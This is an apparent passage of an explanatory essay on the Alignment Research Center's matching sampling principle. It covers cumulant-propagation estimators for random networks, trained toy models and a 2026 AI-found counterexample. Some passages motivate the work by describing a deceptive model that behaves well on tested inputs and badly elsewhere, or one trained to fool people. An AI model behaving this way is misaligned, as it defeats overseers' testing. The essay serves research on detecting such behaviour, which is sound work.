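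The two methods do the same calculations, except that they divide by different numbers. If the presumptions are right, the true average should be within about 0.00003 of zero. The mechanistic estimate would then be about a thousand times as accurate as the sampling estimate, which has a typical error of about 0.03.

Winer stresses that such an estimator could perform terribly if its presumptions were wrong. He wrote that mathematicians had proved the first, while the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) dates the proof to 20 November 2026.

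The Riemann hypothesis implies less than Winer's wording suggests. It implies that the sum of λ over the first N numbers grows no faster than N raised to any power above ½, which is roughly how a sum of independent coin tosses would behave. For large N, this justifies an estimate close to zero, but it does not establish that the values of λ are independent. For example, the claim that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) agree half the time is part of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla, and there is no known way to derive it from the Riemann hypothesis.

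By Winer's account, the estimator was already mechanistic before its presumptions were proven, and it would have been mechanistic even if they were false. If they were false, ARC would expect there to be a heuristic argument that π could use to correct them.

### Attempts to define the word

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other two on average. Requiring G to avoid random choices would not rule out sampling. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a program could choose its inputs with a fixed formula whose results only look random. Such a program would be deterministic but would explain no more than ordinary sampling.

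The explanation π makes this even easier. Consider the case ε = 1, which gives G time for about one run of the network. (ARC shows that this case almost implies the general one, because one can treat the average of many runs as a single run of a larger network.)

1. Pick one input x at random and use the network's output for x as the estimate in every context.
2. The expected squared error, averaged over contexts, is then exactly the average variance, which is the most that the principle allows.
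3. Some particular x must do at least as well as a random one does on average.
4. Let π be that x. G runs the network on it in the given context and returns the output.

This G makes no random choices and meets the limits on time and error. The explanation is short enough as long as the network has at least as many parameters as input bits. Random contexts do not rule this estimator out, because the same x works on average across all of them. For any single smaller ε, π can be a short seed that G expands into a longer list of inputs. ARC would presumably not call this estimator mechanistic, but only the undefined requirement that G be "mechanistic" excludes it.

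A ban on randomness would also exclude too much. In a 2025 post, ARC suggests the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method uses no random or pseudorandom sampling, but says this is not entirely correct. Winer explains why with the Liouville example, in which G could choose its 1,000 numbers at random and still be mechanistic, because it does not rely on the other numbers resembling them.

Winer reports that ARC usually defines "mechanistic" as never assuming, "for any object", that its unseen input-output behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. This applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, G may not treat them as correlated in general. The same restriction applies to more complicated objects built from the network, however carefully someone derived them from the weights.

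This strictness matters because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that people test and badly on others, and an estimator that relies on samples would miss this. Winer adds a second characteristic of mechanistic methods, which he thinks is probably much weaker. They break a network into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you". Examining neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deception would lie in how they interact. Many of ARC's algorithms therefore add up terms presumed to be uncorrelated.

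The usual definition is still open to dispute, because G may generalize from inputs it has run to inputs it has not if π contains a structural reason. In the example with ten relevant bits, G runs the circuit with one setting of the other 90 bits and applies the result to every other setting. ARC accepts this because π includes the statement that those 90 bits do not matter. But π could also include the statement that the network's output for a certain x is close to its average output in most contexts. This would often be true, and the principle does not require G to check it. Someone has to decide that only the first statement describes structure.

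Winer admits that the word "mechanistic" is even more confusing when the inputs are real data. No analysis of a network's weights can show how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so developers have to learn this from samples. Winer thinks this is acceptable because training has optimized the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the world this way (unless someone has tampered with the data). G is therefore allowed to generalize from samples about the source of the inputs, but not about the model.

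*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's question whose author warns that they contain major errors, gives a looser account. The notes describe "mechanistic" as "feels pretty different from sampling" and suggest judging borderline methods by whether they help with ARC's later tasks. That test may be sensible for choosing research projects, but it cannot be a condition in a conjecture that researchers want to settle before attempting those tasks.

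### What could show that the principle is false

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that its statement of the principle is not fully formal but considers it "formal enough to guide our research", because its researchers have strong opinions about what counts as mechanistic. This is reasonable for positive results. To confirm the principle for one architecture, ARC has to produce one estimator and show that it meets the limits on time and error, which anyone can check by proof or experiment. People then have to judge only whether that one algorithm is mechanistic, which can be easy when, as with ARC's estimator for wide random networks, it never runs the network.

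Refuting the principle would be much harder. Someone would have to find an architecture for which every mechanistic estimator fails on some θ, whatever short explanation it receives. Nobody can prove this without first agreeing on which algorithms are mechanistic, or at least on a formal property that they all share. In 2026 an AI system refuted a stronger conjecture that replaced the word "mechanistic" with a formal property, but such a refutation counts against the original principle only if the property captures what ARC meant.

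Individual failures do not refute it either. According to ARC's post, if G does worse than sampling after reading π, the only possible reason is that π did not fully explain the network's structure. This assumes the belief in question, that structure accounts for everything except chance. Someone who doubts that belief could take the same failure as evidence that some networks have no adequate explanation. The undefined word "mechanistic" also makes the principle harder to test, because if a method succeeds in a way that ARC finds uninformative, ARC can decide that the method was not mechanistic.

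In practice, ARC would probably abandon the principle for lack of progress. Winer thinks the evidence will come from attempts to identify structure in a network and turn it into advice for an estimator. ARC's best guess is that this advice, π, should be some kind of compressed description of the network or of a process that could have produced it. But Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. He said good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure would be "a huge red flag", but did not say how long the failure would have to continue.

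## Proved cases: random networks, half-spaces and formulas

ARC has made the most progress on problems that need no advice. In these problems, every number that defines the network or formula is random, so there is no trained structure for an explanation π to describe. The parameters θ are empty, and the random numbers form the context c. Under the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimator has to take these numbers as input and do at least as well as sampling.

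The most complete result is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest types of neural network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that for wide enough MLPs with random weights, an algorithm can estimate the network's average output without ever running it, using less compute than sampling.

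Each network takes n numbers as input. A hidden layer forms n weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each sum. The last layer forms n weighted sums, which are the outputs. The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training, and the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Given the weights of one network, the algorithm has to estimate the average of each output over all inputs.

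Dunbar and Aaronson's theorems about random networks fix the inputs and average over the weights. Averaging over the weights would make this problem trivial, because every output would average to zero. But in a particular wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, an output's average over inputs typically differs from zero by about 0.8, and the algorithm has to work out that average from the weights.

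### Cumulant propagation

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper on heuristic arguments. Cumulants measure how random quantities vary together. The cumulant of a single quantity is its mean, and that of two quantities is their covariance, or the variance if the two are the same. A third-order cumulant measures a relationship among three quantities that their means and covariances do not capture.

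For example, let X and Y be independent coin tosses that each give 1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so the covariance of every pair is zero, yet any two determine the third. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is 1. All cumulants of a bell curve above the second order are zero, so higher cumulants measure how far a distribution differs from one.

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K, one layer at a time:

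1. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants of the inputs are 0.
2. The next layer forms weighted sums. The cumulants of these sums follow exactly from the cumulants of the numbers that go into them.
3. The activation function is harder, because it is not a weighted sum. The algorithm approximates it with a polynomial, choosing the one that fits best under a bell curve with the estimated mean and variance. A formula then gives the cumulants after the activation function as a long sum, and the algorithm keeps only the largest terms.
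4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, the algorithm does step 2 once more and returns the means of the outputs.

In the first hidden layer of a ReLU network, each weighted sum follows a normal distribution exactly, with a variance of about 2. The mean after ReLU is therefore about 0.56, and the algorithm can calculate it exactly for each neuron from that neuron's weights. Errors enter later because the first layer's outputs are not normally distributed, so a weighted sum of 256 of them is only approximately normal. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe the difference, and dropping them means assuming that the neurons have no further statistical dependence.

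A straightforward version of this algorithm fails because its error does not fall as the network gets wider. If the weighted sums follow bell curves, step 3 calculates the covariance of two neurons by adding up powers of their earlier covariance. With 256 neurons in a layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/16. Its square is 1/256 and its cube 1/4,096, so dropping later terms adds little error. But the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore make two corrections. They handle cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately and more precisely, and when K is odd, they also keep one extra total from the next order up.

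### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 has four conditions:

- the number of hidden layers stays fixed while the width n grows;
- the activation functions are polynomials;
- the weights and inputs are random in the way described above;
- the tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Under these conditions, the squared error for each output, averaged over random weights, is at most a constant multiple of ε², and the running time is at most a constant multiple of n²/ε². Sampling takes about the same time, since it needs 1/ε² runs of the network and each run takes about n² steps per layer. For smaller errors, where ε² is at most a constant multiple of 1/n², Theorem 5.2 gives an improved algorithm that takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

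Suppose n is 256 and the target squared error is 1/256², or 1/65,536. Sampling needs 65,536 runs of 65,536 steps each, or about 4.3 billion steps. The algorithm needs about 256³, or 17 million. Both figures leave out constant factors, including the number of layers. For an error of this size, the algorithm has to track only means and covariances (K = 2). It updates the covariances by multiplying 256 × 256 tables of numbers, which takes 256³ steps by the ordinary method.

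A slightly smaller error would require third-order cumulants. There are about 17 million of these, and updating them directly takes about 256⁴ steps, or 4.3 billion, which removes the advantage over sampling. The improved algorithm stores them in a compressed form whose size is proportional to 256² instead of 256³. Updating them then takes about 17 million steps again, ignoring a larger constant factor.

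The theorems do not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend both proofs to activation functions in general with more work. They also give no guarantee at any particular width, since the unknown constants could be large. Because the error is an average over random weights, the algorithm could do badly on a few unusual networks.

### Experiments on ReLU networks

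Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of practical size, with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They used averages over about 17 billion random inputs as the true values and measured compute by counting arithmetic operations.

For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues' best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage reached a factor of about 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most. The gains are in operation counts. Wu and colleagues had not optimized their code, and it often took longer to run than sampling.

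They then tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. Sampling with N inputs does worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below 1/N. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities of around one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

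This is a better result for ARC than Wu and Hilton's earlier benchmark, in which searching for inputs that produced the rare output worked better than ARC's method. But that benchmark used trained language models, while the networks here have random weights.

The last experiment used the estimates for distillation, in which developers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". Wu and colleagues used a random teacher of width 16 and a student of width 8, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce cumulant propagation's estimate of the difference between the two. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than it did with ordinary training on samples. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because a student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

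### Deeper networks

The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. At eight hidden layers, cumulant propagation began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n, the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If the error behaves roughly like this, raising K by one in a network of width 256 reduces the error by a factor of 64 with four layers, 32 with eight and 8 with thirty-two. Raising K by one usually takes about 256 times as much computation, which would reduce sampling's squared error by a factor of 256. Cumulant propagation therefore loses its initial advantage as K increases, and does so at a smaller K in deeper networks.

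The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a public contest to find better methods with AIcrowd, a company that organizes machine-learning competitions. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that the existing methods broke down as networks got deeper, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

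The first prize round, in the summer of 2026, used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. The organizers switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 for the second round. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that this was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change is a sensible way to encourage work on such methods, but success in the second round would be weaker evidence about deep networks.

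The contestant jamesrahenry reviewed the methods others had published after the first round. Several teams had run the network on 66,048 directions spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. Another team replaced every approximation in the standard cumulant method with the true value, which the rules did not allow in an entry, and found that the improved method would still have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, sampling overtook the analytic method at about 24 layers for width 64, but only beyond 48 layers for width 1,024. The two methods were almost equal at the network size used in the first round.

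These results do not contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to match only ordinary random sampling, not the best version of it. They are more of a problem for a broader conjecture in Wu and colleagues' paper, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure. That conjecture could still be true, since a better mechanistic method may exist.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

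ARC has applied a related method to several problems outside neural networks. Each problem is to find the average of a product of many simple random factors.

The first case that ARC solved concerns half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. Given k random half-spaces in n dimensions, the task is to estimate what fraction of all directions lie in every one of them. One half-space contains half of all directions, so presuming independence gives 1/2^k. The true answer depends on how the half-spaces are arranged. For example, two half-spaces that face in directions 60 degrees apart share a third of all directions, instead of the quarter that independence would give. In a neural network, the same calculation gives the probability that all k neurons in a ReLU layer are active at once.

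The Alignment Research Center's algorithm processes the half-spaces one at a time. It starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by a function that is 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside. It then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree, because an exact description could grow exponentially. After the last half-space, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. More computation allows a higher degree. In 100 dimensions, the computation needed for a million samples allows degree 3, since 100³ is a million. The obvious way to find the closest polynomial would take around a trillion steps at this size, but the center found a method that takes roughly as long as sampling.

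Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* generalizes this. At each step, the algorithm keeps only the features of the product so far that are likely to affect the final average. The effect of the remaining factors isn't known in advance, so the algorithm identifies these features using the distribution the factors come from.

The same approach works for random 3-CNF formulas, like the one in ARC's example of a catastrophic model. Each clause in these logical formulas lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The task is to estimate the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause. Two independent clauses would both hold with probability 49/64, or about 0.766. If both clauses include the condition "a is true", the probability is about 0.781. If one includes "a is true" and the other "a is false", it is 0.75.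 The estimator has to combine many small corrections like these.

Counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula exactly is #P-hard, but this task only requires an estimate as accurate as sampling, on average over random formulas. ARC's methods match or beat sampling on this task and for half-spaces, up to logarithmic factors. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC also has estimators with a logarithmic speedup over sampling for formulas with clauses of any fixed length k (k-CNF).

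The results for permanents are mixed. To calculate the permanent of an n × n table, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all n! ways of choosing. In 2025 ARC listed tables of random 1s and −1s among the problems it had solved. The 2026 post calls this case trivial because the products are uncorrelated. If we guess that their average is zero, the expected squared error is 1/n!. For n = 20, sampling would need about 2.4 billion billion samples to do as well. For tables of random 0s and 1s, the products are correlated, and ARC's method still does clearly worse than sampling.

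### Networks that have been trained

Cumulant propagation is accurate for random networks because their high-order cumulants are small. They are small because the many weak connections between neurons do not systematically add up in a random network, though training can make them do so.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with a network that has a very wide hidden layer with random weights. Training changes only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into a single output. ARC wants an estimator that works for every choice of those output weights. Cumulant propagation would not work, because the most important cumulants could be of high order.

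ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients go into π, which makes the problem quite different from the random cases, where π is empty. If the hidden layer is wide enough compared with the number of samples to be matched, the coefficients fit within the permitted length, and ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn them while the network trains. The estimator must then calculate the polynomial's cumulants, which are infinite sums. It can approximate them by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

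ARC has also tried to analyze complete trained networks, starting with very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The models ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. ARC aims to estimate each model's accuracy from its weights.

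- **10 parameters, lists of two numbers.** The model's answer depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers, with different weights in each of six regions. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the model fails only when the two numbers are almost the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.
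- **32 parameters, lists of three.** The model is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched sampling.
- **432 parameters, lists of ten.** The model is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do (one of them, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen up to the step before last), but most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC has no estimate of the accuracy that competes with sampling.

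ARC posed the third model as an open challenge and wrote that matching sampling on most of the larger models in the collection would be a major breakthrough. Some readers found simple formulas that fit the behaviour of several neurons by running the model, but a mechanistic estimate would require deducing them from the weights.

*AlgZoo* also applies a stricter test, which ARC calls surprise accounting. The test adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact used in an explanation would be by chance, plus any surprise the explanation leaves. An explanation counts as a full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For the 10-parameter model, ARC counts 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in the four easy regions and 22 for the near-equalities in the other two. ARC considers it plausible that training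 applied about this much selection but does not calculate the figure independently, so calling the explanation a full understanding still involves some judgement.

### What the solved cases add up to

ARC can estimate the average output of the random network in Wu and colleagues' main experiment, which has 327,680 weights, far more efficiently than sampling can. But ARC cannot yet match sampling on a trained network with 432 weights, so size is evidently not the main difficulty.

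The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which one proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are the first case, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would be to update the estimator's advice after every adjustment training makes to the weights, so that the advice always reflects which higher-order connections have become important. The plan requires solving the random case, since a trained network still contains much of the disorder it started with. But the first case of an induction is often easy, and proving it gives little evidence about whether the inductive step will work. ARC expects that step to be much more difficult.

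The general principle is a claim about every architecture and every setting of its parameters. A proof for random networks gives an estimator only for those networks, and half-spaces needed a different one. In all of these cases π is empty, so they do not test the claim that every trained or deliberately chosen θ has a short explanation. The cases are also not representative, because ARC picked problems that were hard enough to teach it something but easy enough to solve, and its method for random products succeeds when the factors have enough symmetry. The number of solved cases can be weak evidence too, since the case of random tables of 1s and −1s turned out to need no new idea.

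In theory, solving the problem for one architecture, a universal computer that runs θ as a program, could solve it for all of them. Any other network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its own parameters, so an estimator that worked for every program would also work for every network. The closest problem with random weights that ARC has proposed is the random recurrent network. Recurrent networks can in theory carry out any computation, and because they use the same weights at every step, complicated structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance. ARC expected this problem to be much harder than the one for multilayer perceptrons, and thought that solving it might be major progress towards the whole principle.

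## The stronger conjecture that an AI system refuted in 2026

Nobody can refute the matching sampling principle while the word "mechanistic" has no definition. In 2026 ARC's researchers spent around six months on a stronger conjecture that offered a way around the word. Just as they were about to publish their results, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, as part of a collaboration between the two organisations. Hilton and colleagues announced this on 4 December 2026. They released their paper, *Outperforming Monte Carlo in the average case using mechanistic estimators*, in roughly its original form. (Monte Carlo is another name for random sampling.)

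### Adding up the errors

The stronger conjecture is that an estimator can always beat random sampling, by a margin that ARC measures with cumulative squared error. According to a reply from ARC's side under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget m. If we measure m in runs of the network, the expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by m. Cumulative squared error is the sum of an estimator's squared errors over all budgets. If the variance is 1, the sum for sampling is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but has no limit. It is about 14 after a million terms and 28 after a trillion.

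The error has to fall slightly faster than 1/m for the total to be finite. Making every error ten times smaller would not help, because a tenth of an infinite sum is still infinite. Dividing 1/m by ln m also leaves the total infinite, but dividing it by (ln m)² gives a total of about 2.1 for the terms from m = 2 onwards. Hilton and colleagues describe a finite total as corresponding to a logarithmic speedup over sampling.

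A simple case shows why this looked like a good test for mechanistic estimators. Suppose the earlier circuit, whose output depends on only ten input bits, has outputs for the 1,024 combinations that are independent coin tosses, each 1 or −1. An estimator runs m of the combinations and uses zero as the average of the rest. Its expected squared error is (1,024 − m)/1,024², because only the unknown tosses contribute. Over all budgets from 1 to 1,024, this adds up to about 1/2, and the total would be about the same with a billion combinations. A sampling method that never repeats a combination, but uses the average of those it has run as its estimate for the rest, has a total of about 6.5 for 1,024 combinations and 20 for a billion.

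In this example, even the sampling method has a finite total, because it eventually runs every combination and then makes no error. The same is true of any problem with finitely many inputs, so the requirement is interesting only if the same limit on the total holds for problems of every size.

Such a limit would also guarantee that the estimator matches sampling, provided its error never rises as the budget grows. If the total is at most C, the roughly m/2 budgets between m/2 and m each have an error at least as large as the error at m. The error at m is therefore at most about 2C/m, which is within a constant factor of sampling's error.

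ARC hoped to use this property as a formal proxy for "mechanistic". Whether an estimator has a finite total is a mathematical question that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as structure. Hilton and colleagues write that AI systems are much better at working with purely formal properties. An AI system asked for an estimator that matches sampling can return sampling itself. Requiring a finite total means the system has to find something better, which ARC hoped would be mechanistic.

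### Where ARC achieved the speedup

ARC found mechanistic estimators with a finite total for several problems. One is to estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula, where ARC reused its method for random products. Another is to estimate the contraction of random tensors. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. To contract several tensors, we multiply their entries and sum the products over the dimensions they share, as in matrix multiplication. Hilton says ARC studies tensor contraction partly because harder cases of multilayer perceptrons seem to require it.

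The third problem that Hilton and colleagues list is to estimate the covariance of a random vector after a chain of linear operators (matrices) is applied to it. ARC's estimator achieves the speedup here in the worst case, for any matrices, whereas most of its other results hold only on average over random weights or formulas. But a chain of matrices has no activation functions, which cause most of the difficulty in neural networks.

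### What the counterexample does

Hilton and colleagues give only a short summary of the counterexample, not a proper write-up, because the counterexample mostly ends this line of research for them. GPT-6 Astra produced the summary from the internal model's output. They report that the same model can readily reproduce a counterexample from this summary.

The summary describes a random process with B layers, where B is a large power of two:

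- The process is always in one of B states. At each layer it looks up its current state in a randomly filled table, which gives the next state.
- An input chooses a starting state and a group, and the group determines which table the process uses at each layer.
- The first layer has an enormous number of groups, each with its own table. Every later layer merges B⁴ groups into one, until all inputs share a single table in the last layer.
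- The output is 1 or −1, depending on which half of the states the process ends in.

The process uses a shortcut. It prepares stretches of path in advance, one starting at each layer, always from the same fixed state. If an input's path reaches the same state as one of these prepared paths, the two coincide from then on, so the process can jump to the end of the prepared stretch. Occasionally a path goes too long without meeting a prepared one, and the process stops and outputs 0. The summary also encodes the tables so that the process can read one entry from every layer at once with little computation. The shortcut reduces the number of these reads in a run from about B to about B^(4/5).

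A rough count, ignoring constant factors, suggests why the total error has no limit. A layer with G groups has BG table entries, and it leaves a squared error of about 1/(BG) until an estimator has read most of them. If each run took B reads, those BG reads would equal G runs. The layer would then add about G × 1/(BG) = 1/B to the total, and all B layers together would add about 1. With the shortcut, each run takes fewer reads, so the same BG reads equal about B^(1/5) × G runs, and the total is about B^(1/5). This is 16 for B = 2^20 (about a million), and it keeps growing with B. The shortcut reduces the computation needed to run the process, which helps sampling, but it does not reduce the number of reads needed to learn the tables.

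ARC verified in Lean the counterexample that disproves the paper's Conjecture 4.2, a reformulation of the "random oracle error sum" conjecture. Both conjectures concern query complexity, which counts how often an algorithm looks up a value and ignores all other computation. The paper's main conjecture, "average case computational error sum", concerns total computation. Hilton and colleagues call it "very likely false" rather than false because disproving it may require an additional assumption that certain computations are hard.

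Such an assumption would matter because the random tables are far too large to store. An ordinary program would have to generate their entries from a formula that only looks random, and an estimator might exploit the formula. Most cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can exploit certain formulas in this way, but nobody had proved it when ARC published its note.

Hilton and colleagues say they understand the counterexample well enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole in the wording. Lean can't check this judgement. The shortcut supports their judgement, since saving intermediate results for later use is an ordinary programming technique. The encoding of the tables looks more artificial, and an outsider would need more than a one-paragraph summary to tell how much of the result depends on it.

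### Quasi-Monte Carlo passes the test too

Even if the conjecture had been true, a finite total would not have been a reliable sign that an estimator was mechanistic, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spaced inputs, often have a finite total too.

For example, we can estimate the average of x² for x between 0 and 1 by dividing the interval into m equal parts and averaging x² at their midpoints. The true average is 1/3, and the error is 1/(12m²). With ten points, that is about 0.0008, compared with a typical error of about 0.09 for ten random points. The squared error is proportional to 1/m⁴, and its sum over all budgets m is less than 0.01. For smooth functions of d variables, the best-known quasi-Monte Carlo methods have a squared error of at most a constant times (ln m)^(2d)/m². The sum over all budgets is again finite, though the constant can be very large when there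 are many variables.

The method isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that the function behaves between the chosen points much as it does at those points. Under the Alignment Research Center's usual definition, a mechanistic method can't make this kind of assumption about any object. The method would give an estimate of zero for a function that is zero everywhere except in one narrow interval between two of the points.

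But suppose an estimator first deduces from a network's weights that the output cannot change much between neighbouring points. It could then use the same points and return the same number, with a structural justification for doing so. A test that measures only the size of the errors cannot distinguish these two estimators.

ARC's public contest had a similar problem. Hilton suspected that ARC could learn something useful from any algorithm with a very low error for its computing budget, but said it remained to be seen how well this would work. The best first-round entries, which tended to be variations on sampling, met the formal target but gave ARC little insight into how to reason from a network's structure.

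Hilton and colleagues still sometimes find it helpful to give the proxy to AI systems, and many of their mechanistic estimators have the property. If researchers use the proxy only to find candidates, they can check each one and discard those that are not mechanistic. But someone has to make that judgement each time, so they can't leave the whole search to an AI system.

### How much the deeper principle should suffer

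Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample makes them less hopeful about finding any simple formal proxy for the matching sampling principle. It also counts against their paper's strategy of producing estimates by "identifying independent contributions". But they call it "only a small negative update" on the principle itself and on whether ARC's agenda can succeed.

An estimator that only matches sampling can have an infinite total, so showing that a finite total is sometimes impossible does not contradict the principle. Because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, the Lean disproof also has to cover every estimator. It therefore shows a limit on all methods and gives no particular reason to think that mechanistic ones are worse than sampling.

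The Alignment Research Center had aimed only to match sampling since it first proposed the principle in 2025, so it did not adopt the weaker claim because an AI system refuted the stronger one.

On the other hand, Hilton has said that ARC's evidence for the principle is mainly examples where it appears to hold, "a lack of compelling counterexamples", and philosophical reasoning. A lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for a principle that is too vague to refute. ARC's researchers stated a version precise enough to refute, and its refutation hardly changed their confidence in the original. ARC was in a similar position before it had formal conjectures, when people had to judge whether a failure story was plausible enough to count.

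A footnote in Christiano's *Returning to ARC* has the same difficulty. He writes that ARC believes "the bold conjecture" that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method as computation increases. This seems close to the conjecture the OpenAI model refuted, and in one respect stronger, since the best empirical method may be better than random sampling, but Christiano does not specify how much faster the estimates improve. An error of 1/(m ln m) falls faster than 1/m and still has an infinite total, so mechanistic estimates could improve faster than random sampling even where a finite total is impossible. Nobody can determine whether the counterexample refutes the bold conjecture until ARC states it precisely.

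How far the refutation should lower someone's confidence in the principle depends on how likely they thought the stronger conjecture was if the principle was true. Suppose they were 80 per cent confident in the principle, and sure that the stronger conjecture was false if the principle was false. If they thought the stronger conjecture had an even chance of being true given the principle, their confidence in the principle should fall to about 67 per cent. If they had given it a one-in-five chance, their confidence should fall to about 76 per cent.

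The small update is therefore reasonable if ARC always thought the stronger conjecture was unlikely to be true. It is harder to justify if the researchers thought the conjecture probably followed from the same ideas as the principle, and six months of work suggests that they took it seriously. The December note does not give their earlier odds. When ARC published the no-coincidence conjecture, it said that a refutation might make it change research direction. If ARC had made a similar statement about the stronger conjecture before the answer was known, outsiders could have compared the update with it.

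The result led ARC to stop prioritizing this direction, although its researchers could have tried to save the conjecture by excluding examples with shortcuts. They accepted the refutation, and the dispute is only about what it implies for the principle.

### What AI provers leave for people to do

ARC's researchers and visitors spent about a person-year working on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now think this was a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

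It is debatable how predictable this was. In 2025 Hilton himself argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that AI might become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years. He meant roughly that it could take a couple of hours to formally prove or disprove anything a human mathematician could settle informally in ten years. In 2026 he wrote that, if anything, he had underestimated the pace. But David Demitri Africa estimated the same year that well-defined theoretical work might be automated six to twelve months later than experimental machine learning, and concluded that theoretical research would need people for longer.

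The change was obvious by September, when the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other Fields medalists had signed. The signatories said that AI models could now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, and criticized AI companies for using such problems as benchmarks. The following month OpenAI released its 377 claimed proofs. ARC's researchers began work on their conjecture around the middle of the year, so they might reasonably have waited a few months, but they would have needed to foresee a very rapid improvement in AI.

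In his 2025 forecast, Hilton expected such systems to significantly accelerate the mathematical side of alignment research, but thought that "philosophical hurdles" might remain. One reader replied that proofs may not be the main bottleneck even in mathematics, because mathematicians also need new ideas about what to prove. Another asked how people would use such a system if they already had it and each question cost a dollar. ARC now faces that question in practice, and the answer depends on whether ARC has statements worth submitting.

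In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith similarly divides research by how people can check the results. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, and hopes that automating a lot of the easier research would help people automate the conceptual kind safely. Checking the disproof of ARC's conjecture was a task for formal methods, but it took conceptual work to decide that a finite total was a good stand-in for "mechanistic", and later that the counterexample was a real obstacle.

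Experimental alignment research shows a similar divide. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly because success was measurable, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the problem in ARC's first report.

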